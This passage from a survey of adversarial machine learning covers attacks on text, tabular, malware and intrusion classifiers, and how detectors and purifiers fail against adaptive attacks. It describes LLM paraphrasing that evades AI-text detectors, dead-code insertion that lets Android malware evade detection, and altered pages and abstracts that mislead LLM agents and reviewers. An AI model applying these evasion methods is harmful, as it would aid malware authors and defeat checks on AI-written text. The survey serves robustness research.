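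They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. Replacement words needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals, whole sentences needed at least 0.98, and no edit could add a grammatical error. The table shows how this affected attacks against BERT.

| Reviews | Success, original checks | Success, tighter checks | Meaning preserved, original checks | Meaning preserved, tighter checks |
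|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films, long) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films, one sentence) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of the drop came from the stricter rule for single words. Without that rule, the success rate rose again to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points. TextFooler had evidently relied on replacements only loosely related to the original words. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) similarly estimated that 96% to 99% of the word-swapping attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

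These checks are stricter than requiring the correct label to stay the same. A review that calls a film "decent" instead of "great" has a different meaning but is still positive, so a classifier that labels it negative has made an error. High similarity thresholds probably also reject some good synonyms. The tighter checks may therefore somewhat understate the rate of valid attacks on these classifiers. In other tasks, a synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

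### Rewriting whole passages

Language models can now rewrite a passage fluently instead of swapping single words. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared human attackers with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, in attacks on a classifier that labels personal accounts as truthful or deceptive. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite an account and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

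Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive accounts pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of the truthful accounts pass as deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people. The researchers' analysis of the wording suggests that people deliberately used cues associated with lying, whereas Llama made general changes that the classifier associates with truth. Llama's high success rate may therefore depend on its usual style happening to resemble the accounts that the classifier labels truthful.

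Another 349 people judged whether each text followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They rated Llama's versions as highly as the originals. They rated the human versions lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of those 293. These ratings are better evidence than an automatic similarity score, but the summary omits most details, so a rewrite could change them without being rated lower.

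An attacker who rewords a false claim has more freedom than one who edits a film review, because rewording the claim does not make it true, while editing the review can change the opinion it expresses. An attacker trying to evade a detector of AI-written text has similar freedom, since a passage rewritten by a language model is still AI-written. In both cases, the attacker only has to keep the text fluent and suitable for its purpose.

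*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) used one detector's scores to guide a language model as it rewrote AI-written text. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, a different detector, MAGE, caught 76.8% of the AI texts before the attack and 14.2% afterwards. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a paraphrasing model against several detectors at once and reduced average detection to 2.4% at the same setting. The model also evaded detectors that they had not used in training. They say the paraphrases keep "nontrivial semantic overlap" with the original, a much weaker claim than saying they keep its meaning.

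Some rewrites meet a stricter standard. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) altered the abstracts of scientific papers to influence the scores language models gave them. Human raters found the altered abstracts about as faithful and natural as ordinary paraphrases. Rewrites produced by a method borrowed from attacks on the safety training of chat models averaged below 1 out of 2 for preserving meaning.

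### Records that have to add up

Many models in banking, medicine and security classify rows of a table. The columns have different units, and some depend on others. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule to describe a valid record. Some fields cannot change, some have upper or lower limits, some accept only whole numbers or fixed categories, and some must have a certain relationship to other fields. For a record $x$, the attacker may use any change in the set

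$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\models\Omega\},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of rules and $\models$ means "satisfies".

Here is an invented loan application. A gradient attack has changed every field, and a repair step has then enforced the rules.

| Field | Original | After a gradient step | Rule | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 31.6 | Whole number, cannot fall | 34 |
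| Card debt | £4,000 | £2,500 | Cannot be negative | £2,500 |
| Car loan | £6,000 | £5,000 | Cannot be negative | £5,000 |
| Total debt | £10,000 | £9,000 | Card debt plus car loan | £7,500 |
| Lender's credit grade | 3 | 2 | Applicant cannot change it | 3 |

An attack can also penalise violations while it searches. Constrained PGD (CPGD), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, adds a penalty to the usual loss $\ell$:

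$$\mathcal L(x)=\ell(h(x),y)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x,\omega).$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and each penalty measures how far the record is from satisfying a rule $\omega$. In the unrepaired record, the total is £1,500 too high and the age is 2.4 years too low, so both rules add a penalty. The search tries both to cause a misclassification and to reduce the penalties, and it may end at a record that breaks a rule or one that the model still classifies correctly.

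Simonetto and colleagues' own gradient attack, CAPGD, keeps the penalty but adjusts its step length as it goes and recalculates totals and similar fields after every step. Their full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and, if that fails, tries MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search that needs no gradients. The table shows the accuracy of one neural network, TabTransformer, on the records they attacked. An attack counts as failed if the record it produces breaks a rule. LowProFool is an older gradient attack that ignores relationships between fields.

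| Data | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Loan applications | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| Hospital patients | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The model would have looked almost perfectly robust if tested only with the two older attacks. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, no gradient attack lowered the accuracy of any of the five networks. MOEVA still reduced the accuracy of another network, TabNet, from 96.1% to zero. With ten times as many search steps, it also reduced two more networks to zero.

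*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models and included both attacks that respect the rules and attacks that ignore them. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to one kind of attack did not predict robustness to the other. Attacks that ignore the rules can make a model look weaker than it is if impossible records count as successful attacks. If those records count as failures, the model may look robust only because the attack kept producing them.

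Changing a record may change its correct label even if the new record obeys every rule. For example, lower debts or a higher income can be a good reason to approve a loan. These benchmarks keep the original label and rely on limiting the size of the change to keep it correct. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had compared distance measures for tabular data against human judgement.

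### Rules learned from data

Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of each domain. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), only 13 of 53 studies of attacks on tables covered all three of fixed fields, valid formats and relationships between fields. Generative models learn from examples instead of handwritten rules, but the review cites a report that up to 99% of the records they generated broke at least some of the rules.

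In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) extracted rules automatically from the training data. Their attack first changes a few fields by small amounts relative to each field's range. A logic solver then adjusts as few values as possible to satisfy the rules. They tested the attack on a detector that classifies web pages from features such as the length of the address and the share of links that lead to other sites.

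| Attack on the phishing detector | Obeys the rules and fools the detector, rules ignored | The same, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned for this test | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Ordinary PGD almost never produced valid records by itself. After the solver repaired them, all the records satisfied the rules, but about a third did not fool the detector.

These percentages depend on the quality of the rules. When Ben-Tov and colleagues assessed the method that produced these rules on bank data, it accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of those the researchers had deliberately made impossible. A stricter set, from the newer method that CaFA normally uses, caught 75.1% of the impossible records but rejected 11.7% of the genuine ones.

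Learned rules can also exclude records that are rare but possible. One of the hand-checked rules for the bank data requires students to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the clients, but a married 40-year-old student can still open an account. Such a rule tests realism more than feasibility. Realism is worth measuring separately, because a record can satisfy every rule and still be an obvious outlier. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) found that the fast gradient sign method moved census records visibly away from the original distribution. *TabAttackBench* (2025) therefore scores attacks on this kind of deviation, the number and size of the changes, and success.

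Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn their altered records back into web pages. They took 11 real phishing pages that the detector had caught and edited the code and addresses by hand to match the changes each attack proposed. At best, they succeeded with about 55% of the pages. Following the learned rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different kinds of link. An attack can therefore satisfy all the rules in an experiment and still describe a page that nobody can build.

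### From features to working files

Pierazzi and colleagues developed a general account of this gap. Their problem space contains real objects, such as programs. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into a list of numbers $x=\varphi(z)$, which is all the classifier receives. Changing $x$ is easy, but there is usually no formula for turning the new numbers back into a program, and many lists of numbers do not correspond to any program.

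An attack in the problem space applies a series of transformations $T$ to the object itself, subject to four kinds of constraint:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any safely.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of automatic tests that both versions must pass.
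- Plausibility, in their narrower sense, means looking genuine to a person.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives routine cleaning. One earlier attack on a Windows malware detector added bytes to the end of a file. The program still worked, but a tool that strips redundant bytes would undo the attack.

The attacker then looks for the transformations that minimise

$$f_t(\varphi(T(z)))=f_t(x+\delta^*+\eta),$$

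where $f_t$ is negative once the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label $t$. The term $\delta^*$ is the change that the attacker wanted in the features, and $\eta$ contains the side effects of making it in a real object.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a positive score. A malicious app scores 1.0. The attacker wants to add a feature common in harmless apps, with a weight of −1.4, which would lower the score to −0.4. But the code containing that feature needs a permission with a weight of 0.6, so the score is actually 0.2 and the detector still flags the app. The attacker has to add something else, which will have its own side effects.

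Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. Finding such a change does not guarantee a real attack, because the attacker still needs a way to make that change in a working object. Experiments on features alone can therefore show that an attack is worth attempting, but not that it would work.

To test an attack on real programs, Pierazzi and colleagues copied code from harmless Android apps into malware. They placed the code behind conditions that are never true, so that it would not run and interfere with the malware's original behaviour. They wrote these conditions so that automatic analysis could not easily identify the code as unused. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that examines an app's code without running it, and a version of DREBIN hardened so that evading it requires more changes.

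The attack evaded both detectors with every app it managed to build, usually within minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis software crashed, and it applies to an attacker who knows everything about the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but they could not test every function automatically. They argued that the apps were plausible because nearly all the added code came from real apps, but they did not ask analysts to inspect the results.

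### GANs against intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in network traffic. In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) adapted a GAN to evade such detectors, following a similar proposal for malware by Hu and Tan (2017). They used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset in which each connection is a record with 41 features. Some features describe the connection itself, some describe its content, and others summarise traffic over the past two seconds or the past 100 connections.

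The generator takes a malicious record and random numbers and produces an altered record. To keep the attack working, Lin and colleagues froze the groups of features they considered essential to it. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine with traffic, they froze the two-second summaries and the features of the connection itself.

The discriminator learns to reproduce the detector's outputs, unlike the discriminator in an ordinary GAN, so it acts as a substitute model that supplies gradients. Because its training labels come from the detector, nothing in the method directly rewards realistic traffic.

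Lin and colleagues attacked seven types of detector. The detectors caught 73% to 85% of the denial-of-service records before the attack and less than 2% afterwards. Detection of two rarer kinds of attack also fell almost to zero, but these results mean less because the detectors had caught no more than 13% of those records before.

By the standard of Pierazzi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues' results are evidence only about features. Lin and colleagues state that they did not implement the attack in raw traffic, so they never ran an altered attack to see whether it still worked. They also did not test plausibility or resistance to preprocessing.

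A generator that freezes some groups of features can still give the others values that contradict them. Suppose a machine received 200 connections in the past two seconds and all of them failed. Its last 100 connections must then have failed too. The two-second failure rate is frozen, but the generator can set the failure rate for the last 100 connections to zero, producing a record that no traffic could create. An attacker also cannot edit these rates directly and would have to send other connections to change them.

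Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much the results depend on this freedom. They froze about a dozen more features, including the failure rate over the last 100 connections, and repeated the denial-of-service attack.

| Detector | No attack | Essential features frozen | More features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
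| Neural network | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |

The nearest-neighbour detector, which labels a record by comparing it with the most similar known records, recovered most of its original detection rate when the extra features were frozen. Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature separately, still missed almost all attacks. Lin and colleagues chose the extra features at random, so the last column does not show what a real attacker could achieve. Measuring that would require sending altered traffic, checking that the attack still worked, and letting the detector compute the features itself.

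## Can a defender detect or clean adversarial inputs?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a model that had to classify every input it received. A defender can first pass inputs through a detector, which rejects those that seem adversarial, or a purifier, which alters every input to try to remove adversarial changes. Neither requires retraining the classifier, so a company can add one to a model already in use.

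### What detectors look for

A detector needs some property that adversarial inputs have and ordinary inputs lack. The main candidates are:

- Unusual features. If an image classified as "gibbon" produces activations unlike those of the gibbons in the training data, the detector flags it.
- Frequency patterns. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but an attack that changes each pixel separately adds grainy detail. A detector can measure how much of this high-frequency detail an image contains.
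- Unstable predictions. The detector blurs the image slightly, or adds randomness to the classifier, and checks whether the label changes. A real gibbon should stay a gibbon, but a delicate perturbation may stop working.
- Low probability. A generative model estimates how probable the image is, and the detector flags improbable ones.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used the last of these. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, on ordinary images. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of a whole image. For a new image, the detector counts the number $T$ of the $N$ training images that are no more probable, and calculates

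$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

Suppose only 249 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are at least as improbable as the new one. Then $p=250/50{,}001\approx0.005$, so about 1 in 200 ordinary images would be this improbable.

Adversarial changes of up to 8 brightness levels made images much less probable, although the smallest changes were harder to detect. Random noise also lowered the probability but did little harm to the classifier, so the detector measures realism rather than whether the classifier will make a mistake.

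### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their $L_2$ attack without considering the detector, then designed an attack against each detector. The table shows five of the results. The sizes of the changes are average $L_2$ norms, compared with those from an attack on the same classifier without a detector.

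| What the detector uses | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on attacks (digits) | Catches 98% | All attacks succeed, with changes about 10% larger |
| Activations inside the classifier (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, but also flags 28% of ordinary images | Attacks succeed, with changes 34% larger |
| Similarity to the training images' activations | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Attacks on digits succeed, with changes 86% larger and starting to be noticeable |
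| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random (CIFAR-10) | Catches 95% | 98% of attacks succeed, with changes about five times larger but still invisible |
| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Attacks succeed, with changes no larger |

To attack a detector that is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for label $i$, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it judges the image adversarial. The merged model has one extra label, "adversarial", with the score

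$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "gibbon". If $D$ is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 12 and wins. If the attack lowers $D$ to −0.25, "adversarial" scores 6 and "gibbon" wins. To make the merged model output "gibbon", an ordinary attack therefore has to fool both networks.

The detector that randomly switches off parts of the network still caught 60% of the attacks made this way, which could have made it look robust. Carlini and Wagner found that the merged score gave poorly scaled gradients, so they instead attacked many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off. This raised the success rate to 98%.

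Attackers did not need access to the detector. In tests on images of digits, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, with changes only 4% larger.

Another detector turned out to rely on the borders of the digit images, which are almost always completely black in genuine images but slightly altered by a typical attack. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders, it did not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

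### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detection sounds easier than robust classification, because the defender does not have to recover the correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of an original. Suppose a model with a detector labels the original correctly and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A defender can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

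1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$. If it accepts $\hat x$, use its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for an image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and use the label of $x'$.

Suppose the detector is robust to changes of 8 brightness levels, and an attacker has changed the original $x$ by at most 4. Any image found in step 2 is within 4 levels of $\hat x$, and therefore within 8 of the original:

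$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

The detector accepted $x'$, so its label must be correct. The search always succeeds because the original is within 4 levels of $\hat x$.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so the construction does not give a usable classifier. It also does not rule out an efficient detector for a task that has no equally efficient classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the construction needs no extra training data, and there is evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

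Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For twelve of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One paper, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against $L_2$ changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

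The predicted relationship holds closely for defences that come with mathematical proofs. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 levels, and one certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

### Are generated attacks easier to catch?

Tramèr's theorem measures distance from an original image, so it does not cover images generated from scratch. Those images may carry traces of the generator. Many generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a coarse grid, which can leave faint, regular patterns that appear as peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. Others leave visible artefacts, such as the overly smooth textures that DiffAttack produced in the SCOOTER study. A detector of AI-made images could flag such an attack without any information about the target model.

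These traces are unreliable evidence. Websites routinely compress and resize pictures, which removes much of the fine detail that contains regular patterns, and a detector trained on one generator may not detect the traces of another. An attacker can also target the detector directly, as in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*.

A trace also shows only how a picture was made. On a website for sharing AI-generated art, nearly everything such a detector flagged would be harmless. The detector would be more useful for a service that expects only camera images, such as one that checks identity documents.

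### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It then catches 95 attacks and raises $0.01\times999{,}900=9{,}999$ false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx0.94\% .$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary input in 10,500. The CIFAR-10 detector that flagged 28% of ordinary images would raise about 280,000 false alarms while catching 81 attacks. A single accuracy figure can hide how many false alarms a detector raises, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs.

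The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common attacks are and what happens after an alarm. If one input in 100 were an attack, the first detector would catch 9,500 attacks and raise 9,900 false alarms, so almost half of its alarms would be real. 10,000 false alarms may be tolerable if each only triggers a second automatic check, but not if a person has to review them all.

### How purifiers work

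A purifier avoids the problem of false alarms by treating every input in the same way. PixelDefend, for example, looks for the most probable image near the input:

$$\max_{x^*}\ p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

There are too many nearby images to check them all, so PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and gives each the most probable value within its allowed range. If a pixel has brightness 100 and $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is 16, it chooses a value from 84 to 116. A small range may leave the attack in place, while a large one may change what the picture shows.

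*Defense-GAN* (2018) replaces the input entirely. It searches for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to the input, starting from several random points, and classifies that image:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|,\qquad\text{label}=f(G(\hat z)).$$

The generator $G$ is trained to draw ordinary digits, so it should be unable to reproduce adversarial noise. It must also be able to redraw any genuine input. According to the paper, a poorly trained GAN would reduce accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images.

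Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds random noise to the input, as in the training of a diffusion model, and then uses the model to remove the noise. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily closer together. But noise also erases the contents of the image, so the noise level has to be a compromise. In CIFAR-10 tests by Lee and Kim (2023), reported in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, robust accuracy peaked at about 200 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, while accuracy on ordinary images fell continuously as the noise increased.

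After 100 steps of their noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times the usual attack limit of 8. This noise alone does not cancel an attack. In the earlier linear example, random noise of this size would typically move the score by about 0.06, while a coordinated change of 2 levels per pixel moved it by 1.18. The diffusion model has to remove the attack by redrawing the lost detail as it usually appears in genuine images.

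All three purifiers move an input towards realistic data, so they should help against noise that no genuine image would contain, but they should barely change an input that is already realistic. If a generated picture of an unusual stop sign fools a classifier, a perfect purifier would return the same picture, and the classifier would make the same mistake. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) suggests for this reason that attacks made by generative models may defeat purification. Real purifiers are imperfect, so they may still happen to change such an image in a way that leads the classifier to label it correctly.

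### How weak gradients made defences look strong

A gradient attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within its limit, or because its gradient gives it no useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the second problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes:

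- Shattered gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten. Values from 96 to 104 all become 100, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it is. Yet moving a pixel from 104 to 106 would change the output to 110.
- Random gradients. If the defence adds new noise each time, a direction that helps in one run may not help in the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, only about 0.003% of it is left. If each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

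Athalye and colleagues address the first problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence forwards, but replace the part that causes the problem with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. A purifier's output is close to its input, so they can often approximate the purifier as making no change. For random defences, they use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. For long chains of steps, they avoid the chain by searching over different variables, such as a latent vector.

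Test results are suspect if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, or if an attack with no limit on the size of its changes ever fails, since it could replace the whole picture. In the Defense-GAN paper, an unlimited attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were broken.

### What happened when researchers tested purifiers again

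PixelDefend claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, for changes of up to 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% using BPDA. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

The first of two tests of Defense-GAN on handwritten digits assumed a perfect version that always replaces an input with the closest image its generator can produce. This version would leave the generator's own images unchanged, so the attack searched among them for one that was close to the original digit but fooled the classifier. It found one every time, with changes nearly one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

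The real Defense-GAN changed these images because its search for the closest match is inexact, and those changes were enough to stop the attack. A second attack, based on BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. Some of the remaining robustness therefore came from the inexact search rather than from the principle behind the defence.

DiffPure was harder to test because backpropagating through every denoising step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice numerical errors build up. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. In their tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the shorter process. The robust accuracy of GDMP,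 a diffusion purifier that also steers its output towards the input, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the standard test, was weaker against DiffPure than PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs. AutoAttack left DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6%. *ADBM* (2024) calculated gradients through the whole purification process, used more averaging and more attack steps, and measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.8%.

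These tests still judged each attack by a single purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit the same input again. If an image fools the system in 10% of purifications, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$. A defender can respond by purifying each input several times and taking a majority vote. For the same image, the chance that at least six of ten purifications fail is only about 0.015%. But if an image fools the system in 60% of purifications, the vote will usually be wrong.

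Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both cases. They also corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They then tried an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, with no norm bound but a maximum LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original. Broad changes like these survive added noise better than grainy ones, and would presumably be harder for a frequency-based detector to find.

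The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every test except the last limited changes to at most 8 brightness levels. The original figure comes from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

| Test | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with a shorter denoising process | 46.8% |
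| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD with full gradients | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected gradients, any failure in ten purifications | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Smooth changes, majority vote of 128 purifications | 3.1% |

The tests did not all use the same classifier or images, so small differences mean little. The last figure also measures something different from the others, because it uses a perceptual bound instead of a norm bound. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold from earlier work and did not run their own study of whether people notice the changes.

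A defence can look much stronger than it is when an attack omits part of the gradient, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This purifier generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Earlier attack software ignored the gradient through that guidance, which left it almost no gradient to follow, and the defence appeared to have 92.7% robust accuracy. With the correct gradient, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote and to 2.7% when a single failure among 128 purifications counted against the defence. The second rule is very harsh, because a purifier that failed at random in just 3% of runs would fail it on 98% of images. The majority vote is fairer, and by that measure MimicDiffusion did worse than DiffPure.

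Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use, and concluded that diffusion purifiers largely evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. In Lee and Kim's tests, putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

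### Defences and tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer purifiers are mostly tested against stronger attacks. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise to each input. Like Lee and Kim, it uses PGD with averaged gradients, and its adaptive attack includes the adjustment step. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random samples per step, because testing with AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

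A weak test can still make a defence look much better than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on diffusion purifiers. The first approximated the purifier's gradient with a separate network and left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. The second reduced accuracy to about 20%, after allowing for the model's ordinary errors, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. That much computing time might deter a casual attacker, but it is a small obstacle for anyone with a strong motive.

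*TARO* (2026) tested its purifier against Kassis and colleagues' attack, which makes smooth changes to images. The attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while TARO remained substantially more robust. TARO also withstood images made to attack one of the standard purifiers. These results are encouraging, but earlier purifiers also did well in their designers' own tests, and most of the large drops in robust accuracy came when other researchers designed the attack.

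Purification works much better when the attacker does not expect it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) mainly studies how purifiers remove the protective noise people add to their pictures to stop AI systems from editing them. It also tested a purifier on images made with AutoAttack against an undefended classifier. Accuracy rose from 0% to 65.6%, close to the 69.0% on ordinary images put through the same purifier.

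Keeping the purifier secret may not preserve this advantage. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion purifier and tested the resulting images on systems with other purifiers, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion models. With changes of up to 4 levels, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Switching at random between purifiers would therefore offer little protection. However, the attacker knew the classifier, which stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show whether the attacks would succeed if both the purifier and the classifier were secret.

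The same contrast appears with AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) altered 60 web-shop pages to mislead an agent. When the attacker did not know the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. These figures fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker knew which defence the agent used.

Researchers also use purifiers with detectors of synthetic speech, which attackers can target like any other classifier. However, a diffusion model could add generator artefacts to a genuine recording or remove them from a fake one. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore compares purifying every recording to the same degree with using a gate to purify selectively. Its adaptive test uses BPDA with averaged gradients, since exact gradients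 would take too much computation. On images, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure had 81.5% accuracy under BPDA but 46.8% under an attack with better gradients, so the audio test may also overstate how much protection the purifier gives.

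## Does training on adversarial inputs protect a model from plausible ones?

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, unlike detectors and purifiers. It involves attacking the model while it learns and training it to label the attacked inputs correctly. It is the most widely studied defence and works well against the kind of attack used in training, but it often gives little protection against other plausible inputs.

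### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, it usually contains every change of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Training repeats three steps:

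1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack the current model with PGD, usually for ten steps, to approximate the maximum.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.

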